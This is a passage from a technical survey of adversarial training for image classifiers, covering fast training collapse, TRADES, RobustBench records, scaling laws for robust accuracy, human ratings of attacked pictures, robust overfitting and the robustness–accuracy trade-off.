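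Starting the single step from a random point inside the bound largely solved the problem for Wong and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose to 44.01% after 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.69% after 69 minutes with seven-step PGD. But doubling the step size brought the collapse back, and longer training can too. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts only delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th. Other methods detect the collapse and reverse it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) restored robustness with a few batches of PGD training. Pan resets the parameters to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops too far. This prevented a lasting collapse in every run and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

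All these repairs need a stronger attack than the one used in training. Wong and colleagues could detect a collapse with five-step PGD on a single batch. In Pan's experiment, three short PGD steps were too weak, and accuracy under them rose to 86% as accuracy under ten steps collapsed. A developer with only the weaker attacks would have seen the model keep improving. The 2014 digit network may have had a mild version of the same problem. Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks computed against the original network fooled the retrained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than attacks computed against the retrained network itself.

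### TRADES

The min–max objective combines two demands, that the network should label a picture correctly and that small changes should not alter its answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each its own term in a loss called TRADES:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[J(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

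Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for a picture, and D, usually the KL divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second is the largest shift in the network's output that any allowed change to the picture can cause, weighted by β.

The second term does not use the correct label y, so developers can also apply it to pictures that nobody has labelled. For the same reason, it does not penalize a network that calls a cat a dog under every allowed change, and only the first term can correct that mistake. PGD has to start its search from a slightly altered copy of the picture, because at the original the two lists are identical and the slope of D is zero.

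Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with ten values of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01% and raised accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 44.68%. Raising it to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by another 6.0. A larger network, at β = 6, reached 56.61% under 20-step PGD, well above the earlier result of Mądry and colleagues. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) got 56.8% with the plain min–max objective by keeping the best version of the network from training instead of the last. TRADES lets developers adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but much of its apparent lead in robustness came from when training stopped.

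### What an iteration costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure training compute in forward passes. An ordinary iteration takes about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A PGD step takes about two, because its backward pass can skip the slopes for the parameters and compute only those for the pixels. Ten steps therefore take about 20.

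With TRADES, the attack also needs the network's output for the clean picture, which adds one forward pass. Computing the loss takes two more, one on the clean picture and one on the attacked picture, and the backward pass through both takes as much compute as four forward passes. This brings the total to 27, or nine times the compute of an ordinary iteration. By the same count, the plain min–max objective takes 23 with ten steps, and one-step training takes five. These figures are for each iteration, and robust training may also need a larger network or more pictures.

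### Compared with patching a product

A company that patches a deployed chatbot collects reports of misbehaviour, trains the model on corrected versions, releases it and waits for more reports. At one round a week, it would need 1,500 years to complete 78,000 rounds, the number of updates in Mądry and colleagues' training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million synthetic pictures, which amounts to about 244,000 rounds at the batch size of 2,048 that they used for large datasets. The company's retraining also consists of many small updates, but every update in a round uses the same reports, which describe the model as it was before that round of training. Automated searches before release can find new failures more often, though rarely for every update.

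Developers who have only a few real attacks can generate imitations of them to use as extra training examples. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) tried this on ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote in three successive rounds to fool the models of the time. Robustness improved with up to 50 generated examples per real one, but declined with more. The paper suggests that the extra examples may have been mislabeled, or that the model may have overfitted to the generator's style.

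Adversarial training reuses the original image's label for any perturbed version within the bound, so no one has to label the new images. For a chatbot, by contrast, someone has to decide what it should have replied to each reported prompt. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, however, that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of AutoAttack's images, and training attacks presumably produce some of these as well.

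The two processes also differ in coverage. PGD can in principle reach any picture in the attack set around any training picture, while a company learns only of the failures that its users and testers find. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, tested a setup closer to the company's situation. They trained an image generator to draw digits that a classifier would misread, with no original picture and no bound. In each round they added 80,000 of these digits to the training data, trained the classifier until it got nearly all of them right, and then trained the generator again to attack the new classifier. After 30 rounds, the generator could still learn to fool the classifier with over 80% of its digits.

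Dunn and colleagues attribute this to the missing bound, since a generator that can produce any image is unlikely to run out of new kinds of failure. But they also used only a few large rounds, so the experiment can't show whether that or the missing bound mattered more. The experiments with universal changes had a bound and still made little progress in two rounds, which suggests that using a few large rounds limits progress even with a bound.

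Adversarial training is better than product patching on all four counts (rounds, freshness, labels and coverage), and no other kind of patching now in use seems to come close on all four together. It still falls short of ideal patching in two ways. The training attack is much weaker than the attacks used for testing, because a stronger one would take too much compute. Training also alternates between updating the attack and updating the model, and *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) shows that this process may never converge, even in a simple linear case where a robust solution exists.

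As a made-up example, suppose that a feature of a picture is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift it by 2. If the classifier takes positive values to mean "cat", the attacker moves the cats to −1 and the dogs to +1. A classifier retrained on those pictures takes negative values to mean "cat", so the attacker now moves the cats to +3 and the dogs to −3, and retraining restores the first classifier. Ignoring the feature would be stable, but a developer who always fits the latest attacks never reaches that solution. Smaller updates should reduce these swings, because the attacker can respond before the classifier has fully reversed.

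### A rule or a list of repairs

The min–max objective of adversarial training requires a correct answer for every allowed version of each picture, that is, throughout the ball around it. Each update, however, uses only one of the roughly 10^3780 allowed versions of each picture in the batch, so the procedure looks like patching in the sense of repairing known faults one by one. Stanislav Fort holds that adversarial training does enumerate failures in this way. But memorising individual attacked pictures would achieve little, because the program discards them and attacks the same original from a new starting point next time.

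There is good evidence that networks learn more than the individual repairs. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on attacked MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, then used an exact verifier to check them at ε = 0.1. For the network trained with PGD, the verifier proved that 96.7% of test digits were safe from every change within the smaller bound. A list of repairs could not produce that result, because each proof covers infinitely many altered versions of a digit that was not in the training set. However, MNIST digits are easy to classify, and the verifier was too slow to check the networks at ε = 0.3.

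No such proof exists for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but it also held up fairly well against attacks it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, 45.8% with 20 steps, and 46.8% with a different loss. By contrast, the collapsed one-step networks had learned to resist one method of attack and failed almost completely against another within the same bound.

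A rule that holds around the training pictures may still fail around new ones. Rice and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training pictures can keep falling while robust accuracy on test pictures gets worse. The word "patching" therefore fits the procedure but is misleading about its aim, which is to teach a general rule from a series of particular failures. Developers who train a language model to follow principles, and not just to avoid a list of bad replies, have the same kind of aim, but they have no exact statement of the rule.

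## How far adversarial training has got

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% on the 10,000 test images. Its robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 73.71%, under L∞ with ε = 8/255. An attacker can therefore still cause errors on 1,997 images, which is 21.3% of those the network otherwise classifies correctly. With an ordinary network, an attacker can cause errors on all the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

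### The record since 2018

The table shows the main steps so far. WideResNet is a standard design for image classifiers. The first number after the name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a basic version.

| Year | Network | Pictures added to the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correctly classified pictures that an attack turns into errors |
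|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | 33.6% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% | 27.7% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24.2% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |

Better training procedures account for about 14 of the 29.7 points gained, and 12 of those 14 came by 2020. Mądry and colleagues trained their 2018 network only on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Other researchers have since trained the same design on the same pictures with different losses, schedules and update rules. Their best score on the leaderboard was 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022, and no later entry of that kind has beaten the 2022 score.

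The rest came from more photographs and larger networks. The leaderboard entries from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) allow a fairly clean comparison. A WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with extra photographs, a gain of 8.7 points. A network less than a seventh of the size scored 62.76% with the extra photographs, so the larger network added 3.1 points.

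Researchers then turned to pictures from image generators. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million of these reached 66.10%, about level with the best result from extra photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with half as many pictures from a better generator. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two runs and reports that they used the same design, batch size and number of passes. Other training details may have differed, but the quality of the pictures seems to have mattered more than their number.

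Bartoldson and colleagues found that the 2023 network was too large for the number of images it trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million scored 71.59%. They then used roughly seven times as much computation to train a network with 366 million parameters, which scored 73.71%.

### After 2024

Wu and colleagues have since gone slightly higher with vision transformers, which divide a picture into small patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Their best model reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. Transformers need a lot of data. A smaller one scored 56.85% under PGD with 40 steps when trained only on real CIFAR-10 pictures, and 73.77% when 90% of its training pictures were synthetic.

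Wu and colleagues' model improves on the leaderboard because it gets more clean pictures right. An attacker can make it misclassify 21.7% of the pictures it gets right, a slightly larger share than for the 2024 record. The MeanSparse filter and the randomised oscillator network of 2026 scored higher on AutoAttack, but other attacks brought both below 74%.

RobustBench does not list Wu and colleagues' model, and Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's most recent entry dates from 2024. Researchers still publish on CIFAR-10, but often with much smaller networks. Pan's network, from November 2026, has 18 layers and scores about 50%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the same small design and the WideResNet-34-10. In its comparison, a rival method from 2026 scores 48.10% under AutoAttack with the WideResNet-34-10, ten points below RobustBench's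 2022 result for that design.

AI agents have not set a record on the leaderboard either, though researchers have begun to test them on this kind of work. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 140 tasks, on topics including robust training, that required inventing a better machine-learning method than published ones. Five models attempted the full set, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were better at tuning than at inventing, and remained "far from reliably surpassing human-designed methods", though more capable models have appeared since.

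The rules of that test also exclude the method that set the CIFAR-10 record. Agents may not enlarge the network beyond a cap or train it for longer, because Lyu and colleagues want to reward ideas instead of scale. Running all 140 tasks takes about 705 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Bartoldson and colleagues' record run alone would take more than 900 hours at the processor speed they assume in their estimates.

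### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. The bound is also 8/255, but the results are much worse, and the best entry on RobustBench, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. Robust accuracy is higher on ImageNet, where the bound is half as large. The last column of the table gives the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model in Bunzel's survey.

| Collection | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correctly classified pictures that an attack turns into errors | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
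|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | RobustBench leader | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% | 96.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 46.5% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | RobustBench leader | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% | 91.00% |

Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody attacks them. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same design, and the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The top ImageNet model in the table is a MeanSparse network, and its score is based on AutoAttack alone.

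*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0%, though this result is not on the leaderboard. The previous best was 59.6%. The model's clean accuracy is 83.9%, so an attacker can turn 15.4% of the pictures it gets right into errors. The model has a billion parameters and trained on about 1.3 billion pictures from the web. The pictures had captions instead of class labels, so it learned to match each attacked picture to its caption.

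To save computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken pictures with very weak attacks, then finished with a short period at full resolution and three PGD steps. The run took about 12 times the computation of the previous best. They estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

Their smaller experiments show that a larger model helps more when there is more training data. Going from their middle-sized network to a larger one added 0.2 points of accuracy under PGD with ordinary ImageNet training pictures, and 2.2 points with a collection ten times as large. Increasing computation 77-fold, from their smallest setup to one of their largest, raised accuracy under PGD from 52.5% to 68.2%, with no sign of levelling off. That is about eight points for every tenfold increase, much more than anyone now gets on CIFAR-10.

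### A formula for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far the same approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and data, with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures from seven versions of image generators. They measured the pictures' quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real pictures. An FID of zero means the statistics match, and the generators' scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

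They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack, adapting one that other researchers had developed for language models. With their fitted constants, and F for the FID, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of pictures increases. The third depends on neither, so it would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures. Better pictures lower it, but it would still be 0.48 with perfect ones. To convert the loss L into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

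For the record network, N is 366 million, D is 500 million (with some pictures repeated) and F is about 1.65. The three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. Their total corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, very close to what the network achieved. The third term, which neither a larger network nor more pictures of that quality can reduce, makes up four fifths of the loss.

If N and D grow without limit, the formula gives a ceiling of about 84% with today's best generator and 90% with perfect pictures, which is the "near 90%" in Bartoldson and colleagues' abstract. The 90% depends somewhat on the choice of formula. They also fitted a more complicated one, in which the remaining loss is 0.52 instead of 0.48, corresponding to 87% on the same straight line. They measured accuracy for these fits with a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives a result about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

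Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect pictures to train on. That is about 700 million times the computation behind their record, and would take 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024 about 3,000 years. By their formula, the most efficient way to use that computation would be to train a network of about three trillion parameters on tens of trillions of pictures.

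A more realistic amount of computation is 10^25 operations, which is in the range that companies have used for a single large language model. At that scale, their formula gives a loss of 0.61 (about 80% accuracy) with one of the best existing generators and 0.53 (about 86%) with perfect pictures. Using 7,000 times as much computation as the record run could thus be expected to raise accuracy by about six points with existing generators.

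These estimates extrapolate a long way from networks of one design on one small dataset. The formula's constants seem to depend on the design. For a network and training run like those of Wu and colleagues, the formula gives about 73%, but their transformer reached almost 75% under the stronger AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests with transformers on ImageNet. The results of Wang and colleagues, published at about the same time, suggest that ImageNet models are further from their ceiling, if they have one.

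### An earlier and gloomier estimate

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had already studied how much robustness improves with computation. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying network size, loss, number of PGD steps and training length, with either no synthetic images or one million. Among the most robust networks at each level of computation, accuracy rose in proportion to computation to the power 0.01.

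Under that rule, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, so a network at 60% would gain 1.4 percentage points. Getting from 60% to 90% would take about 4 × 10^17 times as much computation, although this figure is very sensitive to the exponent, which Debenedetti and colleagues give to only two decimal places. With enough computation, the rule would also predict accuracies above 100%.

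The record has since risen faster than the rule predicts. From the 2023 network to the 2024 one, computation grew about sevenfold, which should have added 1.4 points but added 3.0. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic pictures, so in their experiments extra computation mostly meant larger networks, more attack steps or more passes over the same data. They noticed that returns were much better with synthetic pictures, and recommended work on data. Bartoldson and colleagues increased the number of pictures along with the size of the network. Both groups say computation alone won't solve the problem, but they are not entirely independent, since Bhavya Kailkhura co-wrote both papers.

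Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt one published setup from its description and code but got 59.92%, where the original paper had reported 63.58%. They checked their implementation and never found the reason. The difference is larger than the gain from 2023 to 2024, so some of the change in the record may come from details that nobody has identified.

### What people see in the attacked pictures

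The remaining loss in the formula could be an accident of curve-fitting, or some of the attacked pictures might be impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the attacked versions of the 2,629 test pictures that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Each rater chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The people later classified the unaltered versions too.

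The people averaged about 64% on the attacked pictures. Assuming they would also have got right all 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling from the formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for both figures. GPT-4 got 44.12% of the attacked pictures right, which on the same assumption gives 85.31% on the whole test set.

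An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named its class, or if one rater named it with high confidence. By this test, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted what they showed. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. For instance, the attack had given another animal the features of a bird or a deer. The other invalid pictures were too unclear to recognise.

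Removing the 727 invalid pictures leaves a test set of 9,273. The model gets 79.49% of these right. The average person gets 96.46%, again counting every picture the model got right as one the person got right too. Removing the invalid pictures makes the test fairer and raises both scores, but the gap between them barely changes, from 16.8 points to 17.0.

The study used only three raters, all from the research team, and pictures made to fool one network on one dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and have put some of the pictures online for others to try. They also point out that the pictures were not made to fool people. They were the ones that worked best against the network, so 90.46% measures how often the raters could still see the right class, not how accurate people would be under attacks aimed at them.

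The number of invalid pictures could also be too high, because some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before they were altered. The model gets 632 of the 2,629 pictures wrong without any attack. People did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions than on the attacked ones, which puts their accuracy on the originals near 89%. So they also got roughly 300 of the originals wrong, which accounts for about three of the nine and a half points between people and a perfect score.

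A picture that became invalid under one attack may have other altered versions, inside the same bound, that people would recognise and the network would not. Dropping the picture therefore gives the model the benefit of the doubt. If all 727 pictures have such a version, the model's accuracy on the original 10,000 pictures stays at 73.71% even when attackers may use only valid changes. If none of them do, it rises to 80.98%. Nobody has run an attack limited to valid changes, because a person, or a reliable substitute for one, would have to check each candidate picture.

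### The benchmark, the method and the missing researchers

The record is 26.3 points short of a perfect score. At most 7.3 of those points were lost on invalid pictures, meaning ones whose class no rater could make out. The other 19 were lost on pictures that at least one rater could classify, and the average person got about five in six of these right. Most of the shortfall is therefore a failure of the trained network.

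The benchmark's bound could do further harm because training uses it too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that ten-step PGD turned into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training would still require the network to call a horse. They did not measure how often training produces such images or how much they harm the trained network, so the choice of bound could account for more than a quarter of the shortfall.

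It is harder to tell how much progress the field lost when researchers moved to language models. The leaderboard has seen little activity since 2024, but it makes the field look more stagnant than it is because it omits the best published results on all three collections, one of which beats the listed ImageNet leader by almost nine points. Still, few groups seem to be working on that scale. Wang and colleagues complained in 2024 that work on adversarial training still centred on small networks and tiny images, and the 2026 papers on 18-layer networks fit that description.

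According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, a company that spent as much on a CIFAR-10 classifier as on a large language model could expect roughly 80% robust accuracy with existing generators. Too little spending might therefore account for about six points of the shortfall. Nobody can say how much additional researchers would have contributed, but the record also rose slowly when many people were working on it. Nearly forty of the leaderboard's entries date from 2021 and 2022, when the record rose from 65.87% to 66.56%.

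## Why the gap remains

Much of the remaining failure appears only on new pictures. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network until it withstood PGD attacks on nearly all its training pictures. It withstood them on only 47% of the test pictures, although it classified about 87% of the test pictures correctly without an attack. Researchers have proposed several causes, and most of them could be true at once.

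### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train ordinary classifiers for as long as they can, because accuracy on new pictures tends to keep improving. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new pictures can fall as training continues, which is called robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on the test pictures peaked at 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the schedule cuts the size of each parameter update. By the end of training, it had fallen to 48.6%.

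The same thing happens with TRADES. The TRADES paper reported a robust error (100% minus the robust accuracy) of 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues ran the published code to the end of training, the robust error fell to 44.1% and then rose to 50.6%. Robust accuracy also declined on other datasets and under the L2 norm, most of all on ImageNet.

| Collection | Bound | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
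|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Larger networks scored higher but still declined, and gentler schedules did not prevent the decline. On an 18-layer network, Rice and colleagues tried penalising large parameters, blanking out patches of each picture, and blending pictures together. None did clearly better than stopping training early, which gave 53.1% when they used 1,000 held-out pictures to choose when to stop. Only more data made a real difference. With 500,000 extra pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best version of the network reached 59.8%.

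Stopping training early takes no extra compute and recovers most of the lost accuracy, so robust overfitting explains little of today's gap directly. But it does show that the network has enough capacity to fit the attacked training pictures, and that past some point it does so in ways that hurt its performance on other pictures. This doesn't seem to depend on pixels, so anyone who trains a model to withstand the worst inputs around a limited set of examples could run into the same problem. They would need held-out examples and a strong attack to notice it.

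### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a training set large enough for good clean accuracy may be far too small for robustness. They prove this for a made-up problem with two classes of pictures, each picture having d values. Pictures in one class scatter around a centre θ, and those in the other around −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, while the random scatter in each value, σ, grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. A classifier therefore can't reliably identify the class from a single value, but it can by combining thousands of them.

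One labelled picture is enough to classify new ones with at most 1% error. The learner keeps it as a template w (with its signs reversed if it came from the second class) and labels a new picture x by the sign of the weighted total w · x. The random errors in the different values largely cancel out. An attacker can make them add up instead, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted total. The shift is ε times the combined size of the template's entries, and those entries are mostly noise. If the learner averages n examples, the noise in each entry falls to about σ/√n. The attacker can then shift the total by roughly εdσ/√n, while the total for a typical picture is about d. For small ε, the template withstands the attack once

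$$\frac{\epsilon\, d\, \sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \lesssim d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Every learning method faces the same growth with √d, apart from a logarithmic factor. The attacker can compute the best estimate of θ from the same n examples, then subtract it from every picture of the first class and add it to every picture of the second. As far as anyone can tell from those examples, both classes now scatter around zero, so any classifier can only guess. When there are few examples, every value in the estimate is close to zero, so the shift stays within the bound.

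For a CIFAR-10 picture √d is about 55, and for an ImageNet picture about 388. The proof leaves constants unspecified, so these figures only suggest how data needs grow. Those needs also depend on the type of picture. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second made-up problem in which every value is −1 or +1. A classifier can undo any small change by rounding each value, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are also nearly two-valued. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed, but it made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

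Results on real image datasets fit the claim that robust accuracy needs more data than clean accuracy. On more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. Extra pictures have also produced many of the later gains on CIFAR-10. But Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a limit on robust accuracy even with unlimited pictures, so if it is right, a shortage of data cannot fully explain the gap.

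The mechanism requires a model that adds up many weak clues and an attacker who can change all of them slightly. Both conditions could hold for inputs other than images. The √d figure comes from this particular bound and kind of noise, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for text.

### Useful but fragile features

In Schmidt and colleagues' problem, the attacker exploits noise that the learner has mistaken for information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attackers of real networks often exploit genuine information. They define a feature f as any numerical property of a picture. With the two labels y written as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging allowed change:

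$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature is useful but fragile if it helps a model classify images but stops being reliable when those images are slightly perturbed. Ordinary training favours any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, trained a new network only on the altered pictures, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. In one version they picked each new label at random, and in the other they gave every picture in a class the same new label, so that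 all dogs became "cats". They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained under the fixed rule scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. This is lower than the score under random relabelling, but it is stronger evidence. Under random relabelling, the alterations might add faint but visible cat features to the pictures labelled "cat", and a network could learn from those. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of every training picture points to a wrong answer, so a network that relied on it would do worse than guessing on normal pictures. The 43.7% must therefore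 come from patterns that people don't notice.

A second experiment removed the fragile features instead. For each training picture, the researchers took an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced nearly the same response as the original in the last internal layer of a robust network. Ordinary training on the altered pictures, with no attacks, produced a fairly robust network. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the trained network had almost no robustness. So part of the vulnerability comes from the data, and a different training set can remove that part.

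Fragile features also help explain why attacks made for one network often fool another, because networks trained separately on similar pictures would pick up many of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by attacks made for the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot account for every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool a network without using any feature another network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 experiment in which Justin Gilmer and others trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Distance from the centre separates the classes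 perfectly, and a very small change to a point barely alters that distance. After a million training points, the network made no errors on ten million random ones. Yet it had not learned to classify by distance alone. Its boundary between the classes was wrong in most directions, and it would misclassify some points on the spheres themselves.

Fragile features explain well why ordinary networks fail completely under attack. They are a weaker explanation for the failures of networks that have had adversarial training, which penalises reliance on such features. But this mechanism is probably the most general one proposed, because a training process that rewards correct answers will favour whatever predicts them, and some predictors are easy to fake in other domains as well as in images.

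### The trade-off with clean accuracy

If fragile features carry real information, a network that gives them up should become less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this loss can be unavoidable. In its made-up problem, each input has one strong clue, which points to the right class 95% of the time and which the attacker cannot reverse. Each input also has d weak clues, which have a standard deviation of 1 and lean towards the right class by a small amount η. If η is 3/√d, the average of the weak clues is right more than 99% of the time. With 3,072 weak clues, η is about 0.054. An attacker who can move each clue by twice that, about 0.11, can make all the weak clues lean the other way, and their average is then right less than 1% of the time.

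A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better on clean inputs, it has to let the weak clues overrule the strong one. In 100 typical inputs, the strong clue is wrong on five. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes only one error, so it must get at least four of those five right. The attacker can make the other 95 look just like those five by changing their weak clues to contradict the strong one. The classifier then overrules the strong clue at least four times out of five, so it classifies at most 19 of the 100 inputs correctly. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack is part of the problem itself.

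It is less clear that photographs pose the same conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training pictures were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full collections. This result and the loss of clean accuracy that Bunzel measured both fit the theory. But from 2018 to 2024 the CIFAR-10 record holders improved on both clean and perturbed images, so the earlier ones cannot have been at a limit where one kind of accuracy has to fall for the other to rise. People may also be a counterexample, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features.

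Some researchers now attribute part of the trade-off to training methods. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined training pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size can make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these pictures hardly changed the network's robustness and, with suitable settings, raised its clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other pictures made the network much less robust. The researchers therefore used smaller perturbations on the easily attacked pictures, and also trained the network to respond more smoothly to changes in a picture. Adding both techniques to one of the best existing methods raised an 18-layer network's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. Some of the usual loss is therefore avoidable, but each of these gains is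 less than one percentage point.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) traces another part of the trade-off to the network's last layer, which normally scores each class by a weighted total of internal features. A network can instead pick the class whose typical features are nearest. Wang finds that weighted totals usually react more strongly to a given change, which helps to separate similar classes but also makes the network easier to attack. A hybrid of the two methods made several existing robust networks more robust. However, the hybrid obscures its gradients, so Wang had to test it partly with attacks computed on substitute networks. Several earlier defences that obscured their gradients lost their gains when someone found a better attack.

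This kind of trade-off could arise for any behaviour whose best clues are easy to manipulate. Its size depends on how well a model can do with the remaining clues. People seem to do very well with them on photographs, which suggests that most of the present trade-off is not inherent in the task.

### How many directions a class spans

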